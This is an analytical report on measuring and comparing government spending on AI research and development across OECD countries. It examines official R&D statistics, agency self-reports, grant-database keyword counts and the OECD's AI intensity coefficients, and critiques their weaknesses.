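# Measuring and comparing government spending on AI research and development across OECD countries

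## Why official research statistics do not show AI

Government spending on AI research and development is public money for building artificial intelligence and for research in other fields that uses it. Research councils, ministries and defence agencies give this money to universities, public laboratories, hospitals and companies. The main source for comparing countries' research spending is the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. It collects its members' figures and writes the rules for compiling them, but its regular statistics do not report AI spending separately.

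The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that governments "should consider long-term public investment" in AI research and development, and encourages them to develop and use internationally comparable indicators of AI research. The Recommendation carries political weight but is not legally binding, and without such indicators it is hard to check whether governments are following its advice on investment. Six years later, *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), a paper the OECD wrote with the European Commission, still found no standardised and comparable data on public investment in AI. The available figures mix money already spent with budget lines, soft commitments and multi-year political plans. Some cover only research, while others include military systems.

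### Two totals

The Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for research statistics, defines research and development (R&D) as creative, systematic work to increase knowledge or devise new applications of it. R&D covers basic research, applied research and experimental development. According to *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), the manual's chapter on the definition, it has held for more than half a century. The 2015 edition added five criteria. The work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A hospital that installs a commercial program for reading scans would not qualify, because the work is not novel. A team that trains a new program on an unusual kind of scan, without knowing whether it will work, probably would.

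Two headline totals use this definition. Gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD) is everything spent on R&D inside a country, whoever pays. It is measured by what the performers spend, meaning the companies, institutes, universities and government laboratories that do the work. The OECD (2026) reported in its March statistical release that GERD in the OECD area was about $2.3 trillion in 2024, and that businesses accounted for 73% of it.

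Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) are a funder-based measure of what governments plan to spend on R&D, at home or abroad. They averaged 0.7% of GDP across OECD countries in 2022, with Colombia below 0.1% and Japan at 1.6%, according to the OECD's *Research and development*, a 2026 chapter on public finances.

GBARD, the natural source for figures on government funding, does not match the government-funded part of GERD. A country's contribution to an international laboratory abroad counts in its GBARD but not in its GERD, because the work happens elsewhere. GBARD also records plans, which differ from actual spending, and governments record those plans in different ways. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), another chapter of the manual, leaves the choice of spending concept to each country, so some report outlays, some budget authorisations and some obligations.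 A country that counts obligations may enter the whole of a five-year grant in the first year, while one that counts outlays spreads it over five. In a fast-growing field like AI, that difference alone could make two identical programmes look quite different in any given year.

### Where an AI project ends up

Governments classify GBARD by social and economic objective, with categories that include health, defence, energy, the environment, industrial production and general university funds (block grants that universities use to support their research). AI has no category of its own because it is a technique rather than an objective. If a health ministry funds a hospital project that uses machine learning to predict sepsis, the money falls under health. If a professor whose salary comes from the block grant does the same work at a university hospital, the money falls under general university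 funds. Both entries are correct, but neither shows that the money supported AI research.

GERD's breakdown by field of research does not isolate AI. The nearest field, computer and information sciences, includes plenty of work that isn't AI. Much AI research also overlaps with areas such as engineering, bioinformatics or computational social science, and because the fields are mutually exclusive, it may be counted elsewhere.

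Block grants are the largest pool of R&D money whose AI share is missing from the statistics. EU governments allocated €130.2 billion to R&D in 2025, according to the Eurostat figures in Portugal Global's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years*. Of this, 37.3% went to the general advancement of knowledge, mainly through general university funds, and another 18.4% went to the same broad purpose through other channels (Eunews, 2026). Industrial production and technology took 9.5%, health 6.7% and defence 5.8%. The 37.3% share comes to nearly €49 billion, mostly in block grants, and universities decide how much of that money goes to AI after the budget has passed.

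Defence is a smaller share in Europe, but the details are often secret, and it is growing. Defence R&D budgets rose by 75% over a decade, nearly twice as fast as R&D spending overall, according to the OECD's science and technology outlook (2025).

Many governments let companies pay less tax when they do research, but GBARD excludes this relief because, by convention, forgone revenue does not count as a budget allocation. Tax relief made up roughly 15% of all government support for R&D in the OECD area in 2022. The OECD calculates that tax relief's share of government support for business R&D was close to 56% in 2023, up from 35% in 2006. Because companies usually choose the projects, a government could be paying for a good deal of commercial AI research through its tax code without having decided to, and without a record of which claims involved AI.

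Official statistics also arrive late, even GBARD, which is supposed to be the quick indicator because budgets come before spending. By March 2026, only nine OECD countries had submitted comparable figures for their 2025 budgets. In those nine, GBARD fell by more than 5% in real terms, including a 7.9% fall in the United States. The OECD first promised a more complete assessment for 30 September 2026, but later revised the same release to remove that date and schedule the full analysis of 2025 for March 2027.

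The last year with a proper OECD-wide figure is 2024, when GBARD fell by 4.1% in real terms after rising 0.7% in 2023. Funding fell for most objectives, with energy and environment down 8.0%. The main exceptions were defence (up 1.2%) and general university funds (up 2.1%), the two categories in which AI spending is hardest for outsiders to identify. These figures do not show whether AI research rose or fell. A health ministry could double its AI projects in a year when its research budget shrinks, and the published series would show only the smaller budget.

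### Deciding what counts

If governments agreed to add an AI category to their research statistics, they would need a definition, and the one they already share is awkward to apply to research. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Because this definition describes a product, a regulator can use it to classify a piece of software. It is harder for a grant officer to apply to a research proposal, which may contain no system yet, or may concern the mathematics of learning or the effects of AI on employment.

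Other official definitions of AI differ. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, lists technologies in its business surveys, such as text mining, computer vision and machine learning. The definition for the national accounts is based on programs that emulate human recognition, reasoning and communication. All of these definitions are defensible, but they would probably yield different totals.

A harder choice, which affects more money, is whether to count research that uses AI as well as research that develops it. A computer scientist who designs a new learning algorithm is doing AI research by any definition. A chemist who uses an existing algorithm to search for battery materials is doing R&D, and couldn't do that project without AI, but the new knowledge is about batteries. Excluding projects like the chemist's leaves out much of what governments mean when they announce AI programmes, but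 including them means the total will grow as AI becomes ordinary laboratory equipment, even if nobody changes a funding decision.

The OECD has recently extended the Frascati Manual part of the way in this direction. It released a draft of *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* in February 2025, and the final text followed as complementary guidance to the manual. Both versions cover machine learning projects. The guidance helps statisticians decide whether a machine learning project is R&D. As software takes up more of the research budget, small differences in that judgement can shift the totals a lot. The guidance is less helpful for deciding whether a piece of R&D is AI. The draft explicitly leaves out any definition of AI for measuring R&D and any method for measuring AI's role in it.

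### Asking the agencies

The direct remedy is to ask those who award or spend research money how much of it is for AI. This produces a self-reported total, and the United States has the most detailed one. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates computing research across federal agencies, created an AI category after an executive order called for a standard way to count AI research. It has published totals since the budget request for fiscal year 2020.

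Each agency divides its computing research among twelve categories, of which AI is one. "Core" AI is work with AI as its main emphasis, such as general methods for machine vision or chips optimised for neural networks. Agencies also report the AI portion of the other eleven categories. Robots, for example, belong under robotics, and broad cybersecurity research under security. The latest edition, NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

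| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI inside other categories | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 (actual) | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025 (estimated) | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026 (requested) | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

The last row is a budget request, so actual spending may not fall by the third it shows, although the White House did propose large cuts to science agencies. For fiscal 2025, the White House requested $3,316.1 million for AI research, and the estimate for that year is now 26% higher. NITRD notes that actual spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority areas.

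The change in NITRD's AI total for 2024 is more troubling. In the previous edition, NITRD put the total at about $3.0 billion, including supplemental funds, based on budgets Congress had already enacted. The new edition gives $3.9 billion for the same year, 30% more. The figure for the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from $10 million to $47 million.

In the new edition, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research agency and the largest contributor to the total, counts 40.3% of its spending on large-scale data management as AI in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. In the previous edition the share was 30.5%, also in all three years. NIH appears to calculate its AI shares for the latest completed year and carry them forward. Its 2024 total for data management rose only from $1,311 million to $1,328 million between editions, but the AI part rose by about $135 million. Some of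 that increase may reflect a real change in what NIH funded. Still, a good part of the best self-reported total in the OECD seems to come from multiplying a budget by an assumed share. The OECD and the European Commission later did the same for whole countries, using what they call AI intensity coefficients.

NITRD describes the series as nondefence spending, yet the tables include the military services and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which together account for about a fifth of the 2024 total. The National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, take part in the programme but have no budget line in the tables. The think tank SCSP (2024) tried to compile five years of figures on federal AI research funding from agencies' budget requests and other sources. It complained that no standardised, timely and accurate reporting exists, and that stopgap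 budgets make the problem worse.

Japan surveys the organisations that perform research rather than those that fund it. The national Statistics Bureau's Survey of Research and Development includes AI as a field. *Indicators Related to AI Science, Technology, and Innovation*, from the science ministry (MEXT), charts the results by type of performer, with companies separate from non-profit and public bodies, and breaks down university results by department. The survey captures AI work that a university pays for out of its block grant, which a funder's records would miss. It also includes research that companies pay for themselves, so sorting by performer does not isolate the government's share. Comparing Japan's figure with the American one would therefore set spending by laboratories of all kinds against federal agencies' budgets.

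Both countries also face the problem that a questionnaire needs a fixed definition, while AI keeps changing. *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that by the time statisticians have designed a survey, had it vetted and sent it out, new subfields may have appeared and the definitions may be obsolete. The OECD revised its own 2019 definition of AI in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative systems, which produce content such as text and images. When a definition changes, a survey office can either keep the old one and gradually miss more of the field, or adopt the new one and break its time series. This problem is a large part of why the OECD turned to searching the descriptions of funded projects, a line of work it calls Fundstat, since a list of search terms can be updated and run again on old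 grants.

### AI in the national accounts

A slower official remedy is coming through the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version in March 2025, the first to name AI as an asset. Fonteneau and colleagues set out the guidance behind the change. AI systems get an "of which" entry within a class for computer software. The cost of producing training datasets goes under data instead, and data services that an AI system needs regularly count as running costs. Statisticians will value AI built in-house at its production cost, which Fonteneau and colleagues expect to give conservative figures.

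The new entry may be of limited use for measuring public research. It will cover investment in AI systems across the whole economy, most of it presumably private, and it is classified under software, which is a separate asset from R&D. A government grant that leads to a published theorem about neural networks would probably remain in the R&D total, as it does now. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029-2030, with tentative ones from the most advanced statistical offices before that.

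## Counting AI projects in grant databases

Research funders already record an abstract and an award amount for each project they pay for, so using these data requires no new survey. *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues, 2021) made a project-level estimate by finding the AI projects in funding databases and adding up their awards. The OECD published the paper in June 2021 as a proof of concept for Fundstat.

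The team defines AI-related projects fairly broadly, including both those that develop AI tools and those that use existing ones to make a new contribution to another field, such as medicine. A project in which a chemist uses someone else's algorithm to search for battery materials therefore counts.

### Building the list of terms

To find such projects, the team compiled a list of words that signal AI. They first merged two existing lists, one from the Medical Subject Headings (NIH's vocabulary for indexing medical literature) and one from an earlier research paper.

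They then used the program word2vec to convert each term into a word vector, a list of numbers that represents how people use the word. Word2vec computes these numbers from a large body of text, adjusting them until each word's numbers help to predict the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. "Backpropagation" should score high with "gradient descent" and low with "photosynthesis".

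Next, the team computed vectors for the words in a collection of AI journals and compared them with the merged list. Words very similar to the listed terms became candidates, and the team removed those that were too ambiguous. They repeated both steps on the funding databases, which picks up terms that applicants use but journal authors may not.

Finally, they divided the list into core and non-core terms. Core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", refer unambiguously to AI. Non-core terms also have other meanings. A "neural network", for example, can be a piece of software or a group of nerve cells. *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* classifies a project as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms.

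Here is how the rule works on three invented abstracts:

| Invented abstract | Terms found | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We will develop machine learning methods to forecast floods from river sensors." | One core term | AI-related |
| "We will record how a neural network in the zebrafish spinal cord controls swimming." | One non-core term | Not AI-related |
| "We will follow 5,000 children with asthma for ten years to learn how air pollution affects their lungs. Machine learning will help us sort recordings of their coughs." | One core term | AI-related |

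The rule classifies the flood and zebrafish projects correctly. But if an engineer proposes to "train a neural network to find cracks in bridges" and uses no other listed term, the rule wrongly classifies that project the same way as the zebrafish one.

Counting projects like the asthma study can inflate the AI total. The method classifies each project as AI or not, and the published procedure has no step for dividing an award, so the whole award appears to count. If the asthma study costs $10 million, including $200,000 for the cough sorting, the AI total rises by $10 million, fifty times the amount spent on AI. For its self-reported total, by contrast, NITRD asks agencies for only the AI portion of their other computing research. The method can also understate spending, because it leaves out projects that use AI heavily but don't mention it in the abstract. There is no particular reason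 to expect the two errors to cancel.

Some funders cannot release their project descriptions, but the OECD can send them its code to run on their own computers. They then return only results, such as the number of projects that contain the key terms. The OECD had already used this arrangement for confidential company data held by national statistical offices. However, outsiders cannot read the matched abstracts to check them.

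### What the count found

The study covered 13 funding streams in eight countries and the EU:

- **Australia:** the Australian Research Council
- **Canada:** the Institutes of Health Research, and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council
- **France:** the National Research Agency
- **Japan:** the Agency for Medical Research and Development, and the KAKEN database of research grants
- **Netherlands:** the Dutch Research Council
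- **Spain:** programmes under the national research plan
- **United Kingdom:** the research councils, and Innovate UK
- **United States:** NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF)
- **EU:** the European Commission's research programmes

AI-related funding in these streams rose about seventeen-fold, from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. This overstates the growth because some databases don't cover the whole period. When a funder's records begin after 2001, its AI projects add to the total from that year on, even if it was already funding AI before then.

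A fairer comparison uses only the nine streams with data over a long common period, leaving out the Canadian science and engineering council, the Spanish plan, the Japanese medical agency and the Dutch council. AI-related funding from the nine rose about fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. This increase is smaller than the 13-stream one mostly because the period is shorter. Annual growth was about 15%, compared with about 17% for the 13 streams. The nine-stream comparison also stops just before 2019, when EU funding for AI projects doubled. The amounts are in current prices, converted to dollars, according to a Science|Business news item, *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence R&D* (2021), so neither pair of figures is adjusted for inflation.

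By amount, the EU programmes had recently become the largest source, followed closely by NIH and NSF. According to the OECD post, the two American agencies accounted for over three-quarters of all the AI funding documented across the period, which is hard to reconcile with the annual figures. The think tank ITIF (2021), citing the study, puts NIH and NSF together at $100 million in 2001 and $1.6 billion in 2019, a little under half of the total in both years. To reach three-quarters overall, their share would have to have been much higher in between.

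The order changes when funders are ranked by the share of their R&D money that went to AI. In 2019, NSF, the UK research councils, the Dutch council and Innovate UK led, each with between 10% and 15%. NSF's share had risen to 14.5% from 1.1% in 2001. NIH is not among the leaders on this measure because its budget is so large that even a great deal of AI research is a modest share of it.

The team also looked at what kind of AI research the money supported. They used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical technique that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. They ran it separately on each agency's AI projects, compared the results by hand and settled on 21 topics. These fell under five themes: general techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical applications, other applications, and a mixed theme covering education,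 training and social impact. In six of the 13 streams, projects on particular AI fields or techniques were the most common. The other seven leaned towards medical or other applications, depending on the agency's job.

### Agencies rather than countries

The coverage is too patchy to add up each country's streams and treat the total as its public spending on AI research. Germany and Korea are missing altogether, so a German professor's grant from a German funder isn't counted, although an EU grant to the same professor is counted under the EU. The American figures cover only two federal funders, NIH and NSF, so they omit DARPA. University block grants are missing for every country because they don't come with project abstracts. As a result, a country that funds research mainly through competitive grants will appear to spend more on AI research than one that gives the same money directly to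 its universities.

The study included no Chinese funder, although the Science|Business headline called the EU, NIH and NSF the world's largest public funders. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) included a Chinese funder, which ranked far ahead of the others.

They started from published papers instead of grants. Using citation links, they grouped about 105 million documents into some 127,000 research clusters. To identify AI papers in English, they used a language model trained on papers whose authors had filed them under AI-related categories, and for papers in Chinese they used a keyword query. A cluster counted as AI if more than half of its papers did. In the 600 large AI clusters, they then counted the papers that acknowledged each of six funders:

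| Funder | Papers in AI clusters |
| --- | --- |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 256,526 |
| US National Science Foundation | 22,984 |
| US National Institutes of Health | 18,821 |
| European Commission | 18,731 |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 16,139 |
| European Research Council | 7,037 |

These figures count papers rather than spending, and a cheap project can produce many papers. Across all of science, most papers in the clusters (86.9 million) acknowledged no funder. Rahkovsky and colleagues say the missing data make comparisons between funders impossible, so the Chinese lead may partly reflect more consistent acknowledgement. I would still be surprised if that explained the whole elevenfold gap.

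The order among the Western funders also differs from the OECD's, with NSF ahead of both NIH and the European Commission. The majority rule for clusters is probably part of the reason. A paper that uses machine learning to study asthma mostly cites, and is cited by, other papers on asthma, so it may well be placed in a medical cluster and left out of the AI count. The OECD's rule would count the grant that funded it.

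### How much the choice of terms matters

Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, built a search query for AI articles a few months before the OECD study appeared. They chose ten core terms and tested 204 other candidates. For each candidate they calculated a "hit ratio", the share of articles containing it that also matched a core term. They accepted candidates at 70% or above and rejected those at 30% or below. For each one in between, they read 25 abstracts that the core terms had missed and generally kept the candidate if more than half were about AI.

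The two teams chose different core terms. Liu and colleagues include "neural net" and its variants among their ten core terms, while the OECD treats "neural network" as ambiguous. The OECD uses "computer vision" as a core term, but Liu and colleagues rejected it because its hit ratio was 28.7%, just under the cut-off. Many computer vision articles still enter their count through other terms. They also rejected "AI", which has 164 listed meanings, including artificial insemination and avian influenza.

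Accepting or rejecting a single search term can change the count by thousands of articles. Accepting "support vector machine", a standard machine learning method, added about 19,000 articles that the core terms had missed. "Decision tree" was rejected because only 11 of 25 abstracts were relevant, two short of a majority. That excluded about 7,400 articles, except any that another term caught. Rerunning the OECD's search today would require similar decisions about newer terms. "Large language model" would be easy to judge, but "transformer" would be harder because it also refers to electrical equipment.

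Even a well-chosen keyword can match documents that aren't about AI. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of US federal grant announcements, found 633 that contained an AI keyword, but manual review showed that only 407 were related to AI, so 36% were false matches. Some of these mentioned "machine learning" only in a boilerplate appendix. Project abstracts are much shorter and seldom contain boilerplate, so the OECD's share of false matches is presumably lower.

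Language differences also make it harder to compare countries. Kimura-Ida (2026), in *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT*, notes that descriptions of Japan's KAKENHI grants are mostly in Japanese, while the big American and British funders publish theirs in English. A term that is unambiguous in one language may be ambiguous in the other. Kimura-Ida tests whether using a multilingual model to compute vectors for whole sentences can overcome this problem.

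NIH is the best case for seeing how far methods can diverge, because several teams have measured its AI funding. Annapureddy, Angraal and colleagues (2020), in *The National Institutes of Health funding for clinical research applying machine learning*, searched its clinical research projects by keyword. Le, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023*, added up the projects in the agency's own AI category. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, ran the title, abstract and project terms of 58,746 projects through a language model, GPT-4o-mini. They argue that simple keyword matching is unreliable because biomedical abstracts mix AI terms with ordinary statistics.

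| Source | Year | Method | AI funding at NIH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annapureddy and colleagues | 2017 | Keywords, clinical research only | $264 million |
| Le and colleagues | 2019 | NIH's own category | $0.6 billion |
| Le and colleagues | 2023 | NIH's own category | $2.3 billion |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 2025 | Language model | about $6.3 billion |

The last figure is the number of AI projects, 9,363, multiplied by their average award of $675,129. Some of the rise down the table is real growth. But $6.3 billion for NIH alone is 50% more than the $4.2 billion that NITRD estimates for *all* the federal agencies it covers in fiscal 2025. A likely reason for the gap is that the calculation counts whole awards, as the OECD's method appears to, while NITRD counts only the AI portion of each. Passing mentions of AI shouldn't explain much of the gap, because the model was told to be conservative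 and accept only projects in which AI played a substantive part.

Funding totals also depend on what is counted. Le and colleagues report higher totals than NIH publishes for the same category because they included indirect costs, subprojects and supplements.

### Fundstat since 2021

The OECD has since used Fundstat to study other subjects. Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19*, used automatic classification to find pandemic research and sort it by the World Health Organization's research priorities. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, moved further from keyword lists by training a classifier on researchers' own assessments of how their work related to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, then applying it to the project descriptions in Fundstat.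 The same approach might suit AI. Researchers know whether machine learning is central or incidental to their projects, and a classifier trained on their answers could perhaps distinguish the two.

Fundstat has also grown. It includes 22 databases, some of them from Germany, Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, according to FCCN, the Portuguese unit connecting its country's funding register to Fundstat. The OECD still describes Fundstat as experimental and as a complement to official R&D statistics.

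None of this later work appears to have produced a new AI total, so the OECD's project-level estimate still ends in 2019, before ChatGPT and much of the growth at NIH. The OECD's newer AI figures, for 2023, come from applying AI shares to national totals. The OECD plans to update these figures for 2024 and 2025, according to its *Measuring AI investment*.

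## Applying AI shares to national research totals

Fonteneau and colleagues estimated the 2023 figures in a study for the OECD and the European Commission, published in September 2025 and corrected in October. They worked top-down, multiplying national spending totals by assumed AI shares, called AI intensity coefficients. Unlike a search of grant databases, this method can cover block grants, secret defence work and company laboratories, but its accuracy depends on the assumed shares.

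The study puts AI investment in the EU at €257 billion in 2023, but only €33.4 billion of that (13%) is R&D. Skills (mostly the pay of computing specialists) make up 41%, and data and equipment (mostly software) another 37%. The remaining 9% is spending on brands, product design and the way firms organise themselves. Quoting the €257 billion as research spending would overstate the study's R&D figure nearly eightfold.

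### The research formula

For R&D, the calculation is:

AI research investment = *R* × (*p* + *q*) / 2

Here *R* is a country's total investment in R&D, *p* is AI's share of its patents and *q* is AI's share of its scientific publications. The patents are international applications, and they count as AI if they are in a core class, such as machine learning, or if they are in a related class and have an AI keyword in the title or abstract. The publication shares come from OpenAlex, an open index of research papers. The newest patent data are from 2021, so the 2023 estimates use a patent share from before ChatGPT's release.

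In Germany, AI accounted for 2.5% of patents and 15.1% of publications, an average of 8.8%. The study's estimate of AI research spending is €10.8 billion, so it must have applied that average to a national research total of about €123 billion. Using the patent share alone would give about €3 billion, and using the publication share alone would give about €18.5 billion.

The choice of indicator changes the German figure sixfold, and the study gives no evidence that the midpoint is the right estimate. Publications account for about six-sevenths of that midpoint, which is a problem because companies do most R&D in rich countries and publish little of it. The method includes publications because many AI techniques cannot be patented, as explained in *AI Watch* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022), which added them to an earlier version of the method.

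Both shares are based on outputs, but the formula requires a share of spending. Suppose a country spends €1 billion on nine drug trials and €10 million on one machine learning project, and each of the ten produces one patent. AI accounts for 10% of the patents but only about 1% of the spending. Much academic AI research is cheap, requiring little beyond salaries and computer time, so the publication share probably overstates its share of spending. Training the largest models has the opposite effect, because a company can spend heavily on one and publish a single paper or none.

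The averaged shares also don't vary much between countries. Across the EU they run from 5.7% in Spain to 11.7% in Greece and Luxembourg, while R&D totals differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A country's rank in AI research therefore depends mostly on its total R&D.

### The Irish problem

The total *R* comes from the national accounts, which treat R&D as an asset that companies can buy and sell across borders. The OECD's *Investment*, a 2026 chapter on capital spending, explains that this measure, unlike GERD, adds imports of R&D assets and subtracts exports.

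The difference is modest for most countries but very large for Ireland. Multinational companies move intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries, and the accounts record the transfer as investment. In 2023 Irish R&D investment was 11.4% of GDP, while GERD was 1.5%. As a result, the study estimates Irish AI research at €4.3 billion, more than France's €3.9 billion. Starting from GERD would have given Ireland about €0.6 billion.

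Evas and colleagues had warned about Irish figures in their report. The distortion could also reverse. Ireland's R&D investment fell to 5.1% of GDP in 2024 after companies moved intellectual property out of the country, so an update for that year could show Irish AI research falling by half even if no laboratories closed.

### From €16 billion to €257 billion

The method originated at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*, Nepelski and Sobolewski (2020) estimated that AI investment in the EU, which then included the UK, was €7.0-8.4 billion in 2018. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* report on 2019 gave €7.9-9 billion for the 27 remaining members, and Evas and colleagues gave €12.7-16 billion for 2020. The total for 2023 was €257 billion.

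Very little of that jump can be real growth. Fonteneau and colleagues also applied their new method to earlier years and found that AI research investment rose by only €3.7 billion between 2019 and 2023. This implies that research investment was already almost €30 billion in 2019, over three times the Joint Research Centre's estimate of *all* AI investment that year.

The list of ten spending items stayed the same. What changed most was the coefficients:

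| AI's share of | Evas and colleagues, average | Fonteneau and colleagues, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and communications patents | 1.31% | 27.9% |
| A country's patents | 1.36% | 3.1% |
| Computing specialists | 1.05% | 15.6% |
| University programmes | 2.70% | 0.4% |

The first row matters most for software and hardware. Evas and colleagues applied a single worldwide share to every country, averaged over 2010-2018 even in their higher scenario. The new study uses each country's own share from the latest available year and a new definition of an AI patent. These changes raised the average coefficient about twentyfold, and estimated AI spending on data and equipment rose from €4.6 billion to €95.4 billion.

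The share of specialists rose partly because the proxy changed. Evas and colleagues estimated the number of AI graduates and divided it by the number of computing specialists. The new study instead counts places on university programmes with AI content. A student place on a programme that includes some AI is a generous proxy for a working AI specialist. This item alone adds €101 billion.

The EU figure for research rose from about €4.8 billion in 2020 to €33.4 billion in 2023, and the US figure rose from €9.0 billion to €89.8 billion, but neither increase can be read as a trend.

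The change also affects the EU's apparent progress towards its target of €20 billion of AI investment a year by 2030. Evas and colleagues estimated that the EU had reached 64-80% of the target in 2020. According to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, a post about the new study, the target was "largely met" in 2023. On the new figures, EU investment was almost thirteen times the target, which suggests that the new method measures something much broader than the target was meant to cover.

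### What "public" means

The study gives the following figures for AI research investment in 2023. The last column is the total multiplied by the public share. Its amounts are approximate because the study rounds that share to a whole percentage.

| Economy | Total (€ million) | Public share | Public amount (€ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU27 | 33,393 | 16% | 5,300 |
| United States | 89,838 | 26% | 23,400 |
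| Japan | 10,526 | 11% | 1,200 |
| United Kingdom | 4,980 | 43% | 2,100 |
| Canada | 2,578 | 46% | 1,200 |

In the last column, "public" refers to three industries: public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. All other industries are "private". The split depends on which industry makes the investment, regardless of where the money came from, so the column does not measure government spending on AI research.

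A private university such as Stanford therefore counts as public, even when it pays for research from its endowment or a company's donation. So does a private hospital. If a government gives a chip maker a grant to develop AI processors, and the company records the result as its own asset, the investment counts as private. Nepelski and Sobolewski used nearly the same split in 2020, and noted that it counted the whole scientific research industry as private, although the industry includes both commercial and non-commercial research institutes. They thought this slightly understated the public share.

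These errors differ between countries. The American public figure probably includes a lot of research at private universities and hospitals. A country that does much of its public research in separate institutes will have some of it counted as private. Japan's 11% and Canada's 46% may reflect how the two countries organise research as much as what their governments pay for.

A deeper problem is that the formula applies the same AI coefficient to public and private R&D within each country. Britain's 43% is therefore the three industries' share of all British R&D investment. If the British government moved a tenth of its research budget from physics to AI, the public figure would not change until new papers and patents appeared. Even then, the higher coefficient would raise the private figure by the same proportion.

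This makes the public amounts weak evidence about government policy. The US amount, €23.4 billion, is at least six times what federal agencies reported for fiscal 2024.

The study also gives two figures for UK investment in AI research, approximately €10 billion in the text (level with Germany and Japan) and €4,980 million in the table. The October corrections did not fix this, and the OECD's data page repeats the larger figure. The table is probably right, because its other British entries add up to the stated total only with the smaller figure.

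### Gaps and impossible shares

Several countries don't publish all the data the method needs. Germany does not split its investment in computer hardware between public and private industries, so Fonteneau and colleagues averaged the public-private ratios of Austria and Sweden and applied the average to the German total. For Poland they used Czechia and Slovakia. This assumes that countries with similar economies have similar patterns of public investment, which is plausible but untested.

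These gaps have little effect on the research estimates. Only Bulgaria, Cyprus and Poland lacked the public-private split for R&D, and together they account for about 1.5% of the EU's AI research figure. Germany's missing hardware data affect how the €257 billion is divided, but not the total.

Small countries' patent counts are more worrying. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so the study assigns them no AI spending on software, hardware or telecommunications equipment. Their research figures are above zero only because the formula averages the patent share with the publication share, and the zero for patents cuts the publication share in half. Slovenia also has a zero for AI specialists, so its total AI investment is €69 million, nearly all of it research, compared with €1.2 billion in neighbouring Croatia.

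In Lithuania, AI patents equal 133% of computing and communications patents. This is possible because the study defines the two groups separately, so an AI patent need not belong to the other group. But the study then multiplies Lithuania's software investment by 133% to estimate how much went to AI. The result is €1.74 billion of AI software investment, which implies that the country invested only about €1.30 billion in software of every kind. For Romania, the study uses university places to estimate that 57% of computing specialists are AI specialists.

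Ratios such as one third, one half and four thirds recur among the smaller countries, which suggests that their estimates depend on a handful of patents. One more application in a year could add hundreds of millions of euros to a country's estimated AI investment. Even for the EU as a whole, the estimates for data and equipment fell in 2023, largely because AI's share of patents fell.

### Testing the estimates

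In the first of two robustness checks, Fonteneau and colleagues replaced some of the coefficients, for instance by averaging the patent share for software with the share of AI specialists. This lowered their estimate of total EU investment by 6%, to €242 billion. Some national estimates changed much more, with France's falling from €44 billion to €37 billion and Romania's rising from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion.

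This check does not change the R&D figures, because the alternative coefficients keep the average of patents and publications already used for R&D. The 6% is therefore no evidence of how reliable the R&D estimates are.

Using each indicator alone, as in the German example, is a simple test of the estimate. For all 27 countries, with the study's own coefficients, this gives about €11 billion from patents and €56 billion from publications, a fivefold difference. The published figure of €33.4 billion is halfway between the two.

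The second check produces the study's range of €220-294 billion. It takes the standard deviation of each coefficient across countries, a measure of how widely the countries are spread, and multiplies the coefficient by one plus or minus that number. For *p*, the maximum and minimum are:

*p* × (1 + *s*) and *p* × (1 − *s*)

This calculation treats *s* as a proportional change, although it is in the same units as the share. AI's share of patents varies widely across the EU, with an average of 0.031 and a standard deviation of about 0.023, roughly three-quarters of the average. But multiplying the coefficient by 1.023 or 0.977 changes it by only 2.3%. Small shares have small standard deviations, so they get narrow bands regardless of their true error.

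For German AI research, this procedure gives a range of about €10.5-11.1 billion. A more common approach, adding and subtracting the standard deviation, would give a range of 0.2% to 4.8% for the German patent share alone. The data and equipment category has a range of plus or minus 25% because its coefficients are larger and vary more.

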